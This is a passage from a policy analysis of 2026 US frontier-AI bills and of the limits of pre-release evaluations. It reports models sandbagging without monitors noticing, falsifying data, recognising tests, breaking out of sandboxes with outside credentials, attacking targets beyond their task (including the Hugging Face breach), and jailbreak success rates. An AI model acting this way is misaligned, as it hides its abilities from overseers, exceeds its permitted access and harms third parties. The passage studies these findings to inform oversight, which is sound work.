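| Frontier | Those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents |
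| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire an independent verification organization |

A developer falls in the top tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test, so one that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would be excluded. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller firms, but officials could not extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing power unless Congress amended it.

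The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets an unusual standard for very large developers, whose precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the drug-style review that Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023, except that the bill counts only catastrophes against the model, and it defines them much as California's SB 53 does. An awkward consequence of a cost-benefit test is that developers can justify more catastrophic risk for more useful models.

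The definition closes a loophole in some company frameworks. It lets a developer disregard information that the public can already get elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model (the bill's term for a general-purpose model). A developer could not disregard a dangerous answer just by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That clause might have ruled out the export-control letter of June 12, although Howard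 Lutnick could have argued that the letter concerned foreign military intelligence, not an imminent catastrophe.

### How an independent verification organization would work

An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's safety practices. Under the July bill, the process would go like this:

1. An applicant for a license sends the Commerce Department a plan that sets out its proposed benchmarks and methods, how it would make a developer correct problems, and its staff's qualifications.
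2. The under secretary grants the license after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
3. A very large developer hires the IVO and gives it access to unredacted records at any time.
4. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards meet the cost-benefit standard.
5. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it refers the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

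An IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives the IVO a reason, which an ordinary auditor may lack, to report problems.

An IVO would also have a broader job than the auditor in Illinois. It would judge whether a company's framework is good enough, while the auditor will check only whether the company has followed it. But IVOs would design their own tests, so two of them could judge the same model differently, even if the government had approved both methods.

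Supporters consider this flexibility the purpose of the design. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, but that a competitive market of accountable verifiers can. Competition could also weaken standards if developers choose the IVO with the least demanding requirements. The main protection against this is the threat of license revocation, which depends heavily on the under secretary's willingness to revoke licenses.

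It is less clear what happens when a developer ignores its IVO. Transformer reported in June that an aide to Trahan had promised a bill requiring companies to do whatever the IVO considered necessary. The July text is weaker. It lets the under secretary write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the June draft of the Obernolte–Trahan proposals, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, consistent with its June call for mandatory evaluations. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, praised the spending thresholds for sparing smaller innovators federal red tape.

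### The Senate draft

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a different approach, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Developers would have a "duty of care", meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test the models.

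The negotiators had not decided how the government would block a model but were considering a role for the federal courts. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. Stan (2026) also noted that the draft would override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Advocacy groups objected to letting companies set the standard. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

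### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

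Much of this sounds like the FRONTIER Act, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out several differences that make it weaker:

- Evaluators would certify themselves instead of applying for a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
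- Commerce would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules.

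Hashim considers the draft better than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He attributes the draft's weaknesses to Anthropic's wish to protect itself from an administration that had targeted it. That is a plausible reason for wanting a court involved, since the June order was issued without a public explanation and may not have been lawful. It doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves or why officials should have no power to write standards.

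An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as a version of the Advanced AI Framework the company had promoted since June. But in June, Amodei had compared the system he wanted to aircraft inspections, with a government agency able to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The October draft replaced "unacceptable" with "imminent" and gave the decision to a court. The draft was closer to Anthropic's 2024 position on SB 1047, when the company objected to most enforcement before harm occurred.

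After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, acknowledged that the clause on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

### The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and stricter bills followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The full discussion draft followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. By then Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not formally backed the new version.

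*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and each would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would set up a licensing system in which developers need approval before release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and has no binding federal safety standards.

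The SAFE AI Act has two other provisions that the competing bills lack. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

The table uses the July text for FRONTIER unless it says otherwise.

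| Bill | Models covered | Who tests | Standard | Who can stop a release | Timing | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ operations, with IVOs only for very large developers | IVOs | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary, if the risk is imminent | Frameworks and audits a year after enactment | July: mostly overridden. November: allowed |
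| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators | Set by the government | Commerce secretary | Emergency power almost at once, most duties after 18 months | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced frontier models | IVOs | The conditions for approval | The regulator, by withholding approval | Approval before release | Allowed |
| Senate draft, September | Not settled | Government auditors | Reasonable care | Not settled, possibly with a role for courts | Not settled | Overridden for certain risks |
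| Anthropic's draft, October | Frontier models | Evaluators that certify themselves | No federal standard for a safe model | A federal court, if the risk is imminent | Periodic evaluations | Overridden |

### One model under three bills

Suppose outside testers find that a new model gives substantial help with cyberattacks. They know of nobody who is about to use it in an attack, and the developer wants to release it next week.

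Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could stop the release by withholding approval. It could cite the testers' finding as its reason and would not have to prove that an attack was close. The developer would have to wait or improve its safeguards.

Under the SAFE AI Act, whether the developer could release the model would depend on the date. Once the act's standards were in force, government evaluators would run their own tests, and the commerce secretary could block the model if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. For the first 18 months, the secretary would have little besides the emergency power. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes this power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The hypothetical model poses a serious danger but perhaps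 not an immediate one, so the developer could probably release it during that period.

Under Anthropic's draft, probably only the developer could stop the model's release, by voluntarily holding it back. The evaluators would have no imminent risk to report within 72 hours, the Commerce Department would have no case to take to court, and a state could not suspend the model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

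The July version of FRONTIER also requires an imminent risk, so in this case it may differ less from Anthropic's draft than the criticism suggests. But it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. The secretary could therefore argue that a model on the market creates such a chance today, even if the disaster may be years away. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. FRONTIER would let the secretary act first and defend that reading afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before acting.

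### Federal preemption

When Congress preempts state law, it can set a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules, or a floor, which overrides only weaker ones. Companies that operate nationally often prefer a ceiling because it gives them one set of rules. A weak federal ceiling could leave the public worse off than no federal law, because it could override the disclosure laws for frontier models that California, New York and Illinois already have.

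The Obernolte–Trahan proposals moved steadily away from barring stricter state rules. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. Anton Leicht, cited in Transformer, thought the preemption was worth accepting to start building federal expertise, because waiting for a better bill would lose time.

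The July bill narrowed the clause to new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It did not affect laws on how people use AI or laws protecting children, but Trahan made clear in her summary that it was aimed at the three states' frontier laws. Her November revision set a minimum standard that would keep more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

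Anthropic's draft in October had proposed overriding stronger state laws. By December none of the three main bills did this, so any effect the company's lobbying may have had on this point lasted less than two months.

### Amodei's November plan

Amodei himself called for a floor on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the five principles he proposed for companies at or near the frontier:

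1. Developers must assess a model's risks before they start training it, use it internally or release it, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or approved third parties must test and audit the models, and an authority can block training, internal use or release if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators must have nearly the same access as employees.
4. After a large advance in capability, a company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
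5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching safety and security standards, or the authority can stop their training or deployment.

Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. It would give researchers time to study each model before it helped make another.

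The plan differs sharply from the bill that Anthropic had been circulating six weeks earlier.

| | October draft | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Certify themselves | Government, or third parties it approves |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards below the standard |
| Who can stop it | A court | An authority following clear procedures |
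| Stricter state laws | Overridden | Allowed in many areas |

The criticism of the draft may have changed the company's position, and so may the election, which made a lenient bill less likely to pass. The essay also commits Anthropic to less than a bill would. Lobbyists and legislators would still have to turn "unacceptable risk" and "clear procedures" into law, and the October draft shows how much can change at that stage.

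Some critics thought even the November plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz saw the five principles as a minimum for effective legislation, but thought Anthropic's idea of best practice was still badly inadequate.

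### Is the plan regulatory capture?

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had helped stop the May order, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a fuller version of the argument by Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup. He argued that rules for companies that can afford many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

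The second complaint has some force because officials approved OpenAI's customers one by one over the summer. Amodei answers that the authority should follow clear procedures, but he does not specify most of them.

The charge of capture is harder to sustain because the plan would slow Anthropic's own work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, so a rule against using a new model to build the next one would affect much of what the company does. Anthropic has begun testing such a rule on itself, with an exemption for safety work and a wait of 14 days, while the legal wait would be four to six times as long. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

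Large rivals would face the same rules. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and one of its staff had spoken of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. Google would have to wait after any release that was a big enough advance. Companies well behind the frontier would not have to wait and could use the time to catch up, so a rule meant to protect the leaders could help their competitors.

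The moat argument still has some force here, because Anthropic has already paid for some of these precautions and a law would make its rivals and any newcomer pay for them too. But Congress has not adopted the plan, so no one has captured a policy outcome yet.

The October draft is better evidence of self-interest because it would have made stopping Anthropic's models harder for the government and removed state laws that the company has to obey.

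### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Trump could veto it, and he suggested in September that existing law already gave the government adequate tools. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety rules but considers the scope and timing uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coolly.

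Democrats have not agreed on one design either. Maria Cantwell, who could again chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October under which auditors would verify that a model met federal safeguards before its release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the framework would also require human oversight of AI in hiring, health care and credit, and give people a way to challenge such decisions. These requirements go well beyond the catastrophic risks that the FRONTIER Act addresses.

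Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted a narrower bill passed before the end of 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, which he introduced with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

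Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

The SAFE AI Act would apply to models before their release, but most of its duties would not begin until mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027 and Trump signed it immediately.

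## What passing an evaluation shows about risk

Under the main federal bills of 2026, somebody tests a frontier model and somebody draws a conclusion from the result. The conclusion is fairly easy when the testers find a dangerous ability. When they find nothing, an official who decides that the model is safe enough to release is making five assumptions:

1. The testers brought out everything the model can do.
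2. The model will behave in use as it behaved in the test.
3. The test resembles the real threat.
4. The passing mark corresponds to a risk that the public can accept.
5. The model and the tools connected to it will stay the same.

Much of the recent evidence on these assumptions is about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. Several groups tested it and got noticeably different results.

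### Did the testers bring out the model's full ability?

A model can score badly because the testers used it poorly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of questions matters when models are asked whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They picked the best set of up to five questions for each model separately. An earlier team had picked one set using a single model and applied it to all the others. That fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was a simple yes-or-no task, and a test of whether a model can help with weeks of laboratory work probably leaves much more room for this kind of error.

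Anthropic ran a test of this harder kind on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Teams of scientists had 16 hours to complete demanding research tasks with the model's help. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the teams had significant trouble with the software around the model, and a better-equipped team might have got further with the same model.

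Models might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably not catch a model that sandbagged covertly. These tests measured whether Astra can sandbag, so they are not evidence that it does so unprompted.

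Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging in Mythos 5.1, the model before Mythos 5.2. It sampled 800 transcripts, 500 from tests on chemical and biological weapons and 300 from hacking tests, and had another model grade them. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic calls the audit lightweight, and the grader could detect only sandbagging that was visible in the transcripts.

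### Can the model tell a test from real use?

Li and colleagues, who included staff from the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling the two apart. A score of 0.89 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest.

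A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and may not act on it if it does. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, measured how often Astra wrote in its reasoning, unprompted, that it might be in a test. It did so in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. At a lower setting, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate was not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model so often recognized that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

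Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognize tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then misbehaved more in some cases, but still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognition therefore explained only part of its improvement over those models. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models mention being in a test, it has little effect on what they do.

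OpenAI's own data also suggest a small effect. The company reran 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and Astra had 53% fewer cases of serious misbehavior than Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, the difference was about 57%, so voiced suspicion does not explain why Astra did better.

Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words on an early version of Mythos 5.1. In a long simulated conversation with a lonely user, the tool's output described the exchange as a graded exercise well before the model's visible reasoning mentioned the possibility. Evaluations can also overstate risk. In some tests, the same version appeared to think the setting was fake and took an unauthorized action anyway, so its test record may look worse than its behavior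 in real use.

Tests of the newest Claude models show how hard it is to tell whether a model is behaving better or has become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic gave the models over 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They could complete most of the tasks only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and its public version also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

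*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. A law that requires a model to pass an evaluation before release would need a rule for this outcome, which is neither a pass nor a failure.

### Does the test resemble the threat?

After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test for the same kind of behavior. The test gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and included an easier target outside the assigned task. Attacking that target counted as a failure. At the highest effort setting, Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI featured Astra's 0% result in its launch announcement.

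The UK AI Security Institute also tested whether Astra would stay within its task, but based the test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. It simulated a hard security exercise in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute made it clearer that the internet was off limits, this fell to 2 of 500.

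| Test of Astra | Who ran it | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard hacking problems with a planted target | OpenAI | Attacking the planted target | 0% |
| Office tasks after a second AI model has blocked an action | OpenAI | Retrying or getting around the block | 0% |
| Office tasks with an access warning | OpenAI | Working around the warning | 19% |
| Security exercise, internet access not mentioned in the rules | UK AI Security Institute | Attacking outside targets | 12% |
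| Security exercise, internet clearly off limits | UK AI Security Institute | Attacking outside targets | 0.4% |

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that a lack of failures in these tests does not show that Astra is reliable elsewhere. An official who saw only the first two rows might conclude that Astra always respects limits.

The institute's result is also limited because Astra often considered, correctly, that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the target is simulated, the 12% figure is weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute was still studying this. It also noted that other companies' models had mistaken parts of real systems for simulations before acting outside their task, so a model's belief that a target is fake is a poor safeguard.

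The results of safeguard tests depend just as much on the threat they simulate. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with harmful requests, first directly and then using five attack methods. The Llama models seemed robust to direct requests, but under attack they gave harmful answers several times as often, and in some cases orders of magnitude more often. The Claude models remained robust and sometimes gave fewer harmful answers under attack. A regulator who tested only direct requests could have approved a model whose safeguards fail against deliberate attackers, the people they most need to stop.

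### Does the passing mark match a tolerable risk?

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. This definition is fairly concrete, although it gives no number for "many". But it covers only what a model can do, not how much damage to expect or how much to accept.

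Anthropic's biology thresholds are less clearly defined. Experts estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to repeat without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that this was still below its higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what number would have been too high. Without such a number, every new model can pass even if each is somewhat more dangerous than the last.

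Mowshowitz also disagreed with Anthropic's judgment that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up this research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a slightly different internal model, but Mowshowitz thought it meant Anthropic could not be confident that the evaluated model was below the threshold.

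A company can also decide what a score means after seeing it. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. These are good reasons to distrust the test, but they would have applied equally if the model had scored lower. A law that made release conditional on evaluations would need to specify beforehand whether the test counts.

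The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, notes that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Even with a perfect measurement, the official would therefore still have to make a political choice about how much risk to impose on the public. The measurement would also leave out harms that no test covers, such as lost jobs.

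### What changes after the test?

The model that people use may differ slightly from the one that outsiders tested. Apollo examined a near-final version of Astra, and METR got an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. Developers also keep changing the product after release. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", agents built on Astra that run continuously. Such agents have many more chances to make a mistake than a model that answers one question at a time.

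Instructions alone can greatly change how often a model causes harm. OpenAI tested its models on office software with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for permission. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A business that builds a product on a model and writes different instructions may get a rate closer to the one without the policy.

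Further training can also create problems that the original tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so rerunning those tests would not have revealed the problem. Developers can also make a model more capable without further training, by letting it use more computing power for each answer.

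### How much can a test with no failures rule out?

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing on every attempt, regardless of the results of other attempts. The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 attempts is then (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. A higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so testers who saw none can take 3 in 1,000 as their 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

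Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. At a limit of 3 in 1,000, a million similar attempts would produce about 3,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. The table applies this calculation to two results for Astra.

| Test | Attempts with no failure | Upper limit on failures per million attempts |
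|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Apollo's data-labeling task, with prompts that explained the harm of false data | 20,000 | 150 |
| OpenAI's rerun of staff coding tasks, most severe category only | 54,218 | 55 |

These limits hold only for attempts like the ones in the test. Apollo's clean result, for example, came from prompts that explained why false data would do harm. Without the explanation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no failures, and a test of 1,000 runs would have an 18% chance.

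Most testing cannot rule out very rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure. The remaining uncertainty matters much more if one failure could shut down a hospital than if it would only produce a badly written email.

The calculation underestimates the risk when someone is trying to make the model fail. Attackers learn from each attempt, so their chance of success does not stay at *p*. Once an attacker finds a method that works, they can reuse it and share it, and the model may go from almost never failing to failing almost every time the method is used. Suppose ordinary users would trigger a weakness once in ten million conversations. A test of 1,000 random conversations would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could exploit it thousands of times,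 so 3,000 failures per million would no longer be an upper limit.

Attackers usually get more than one try, and OpenAI tries to allow for this in one of its tests of safeguards. An attacking program adapts to the model's answers, and the model gets credit only if it resists every attack in a series. Scores averaged over single attempts look much better. In OpenAI's tests of hidden malicious instructions, such as a command buried in a web page, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on average. The security firm Gray Swan also tested this kind of attack and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Gray Swan used a different set of attacks, so its results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

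More testing time helps only if the testers search as inventively as attackers will. Participants in Anthropic's long bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak, but Amazon found a narrower bypass within days of the release.

### Why is a failure stronger evidence than a pass?

If a model breaks into a well-protected computer during a test, this proves that it could break into that computer, whatever later tests find. If it does not break in, the model may be incapable, or the testers may have used it badly, picked the wrong targets or stopped too soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that finding no risks through red-teaming does not mean the risks are low, because testers often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources.

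In a hypothetical example, officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones fail their test. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 75%. If it passes, the probability falls only to about 10%.

The difference arises because this test misses dangerous models much more often than it raises false alarms. That seems realistic for tests of ability, since a model can rarely break into a computer by accident. It is less clearly realistic for tests of behavior. For example, Astra's attacks in the British simulation would be a partly false alarm if the model attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake. Even when a model does have a dangerous ability, that alone does not show how large the overall risk is.

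### How a safety case combines evidence

Because no single test can support the conclusion that a model is safe enough, some developers and researchers want companies to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. For a model that is good at hacking, the argument might go like this:

1. The author lists the ways the model could contribute to a serious attack, such as by helping a criminal or by acting on its own.
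2. For each of them, the author makes a claim, for example that the safeguards will stop a criminal from getting useful help.
3. The author supports each claim with several kinds of evidence, such as attacks by outside testers, records of how people used earlier models, and checks on the training process.
4. The author explains what would prove the claim wrong, and how the company would notice after release.

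Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on an earlier model called Mythos Preview, has much of this structure. It describes a threat and the specific ways that threat could arise. Its evidence covers how people use the model, experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and the model's relevant abilities, such as keeping secrets.

An argument of this kind can include evidence that a test score leaves out. Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated tests, but the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain. Under a release condition based only on test scores, the newer model would have counted as the safer one.

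A safety case can fail if several of its parts depend on the same thing. OpenAI's confidence in Astra is based on tests of the model's behavior and on monitors that watch it in use. Both the monitors and the checks for whether the model recognized a test rely partly on its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehavior less often than that of earlier models, which weakens the evidence from both the tests and the monitors. The company considers the model's own alignment the main protection and reports that it has improved, but the tests that show this improvement may be unreliable if Astra recognized them as tests.

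Safety cases for AI also depend more on judgment than those in older industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior.

### The case for release gates

Testing is still useful because it can find a danger before release, as it did with Astra. OpenAI's evaluation placed the model at the Critical level for hacking, a first for the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company then encrypted copies of the model, isolated it more strictly, monitored everything it did and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. Without the test, it would have had less reason to take these steps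 before releasing the model to the public.

OpenAI did this under its own framework, which it can rewrite. A law could require the same of unwilling companies. A test is easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful, because an inspector can check which version of a model the company tested, how many attempts it made and what happened. Another group can then repeat the test or try a harder one. This is worth doing, since the British institute found 60 failures and OpenAI had found none in its own test of a similar danger.

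Testers can also improve a weak test. Within months of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute had all added tests for models that go beyond their assigned task. Li and colleagues published their tools so that evaluators can measure test recognition, and they recommend reporting it alongside safety results. Such improvements are a reason to let a regulator update the tests instead of fixing them in a statute. Companies will release models in the meantime, so the prospect of better tests doesn't justify delaying a law until the tests are perfect.

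Support for testing before release extends beyond the West. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose co-leads are in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends it for dangers that could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent took part, although the report does not represent their companies' views. It also finds that most of the 24 countries it assessed are weaker at technical evaluation than at setting up institutions, so many governments could set up a testing requirement more easily than they could run it well.

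A serious failure in an evaluation is usually enough evidence to hold a model back until the developer has dealt with it. Because testing has limits, a pass better supports the gradual release with repeated testing that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 than an immediate release to everyone.

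## The harms that evaluation gates leave out

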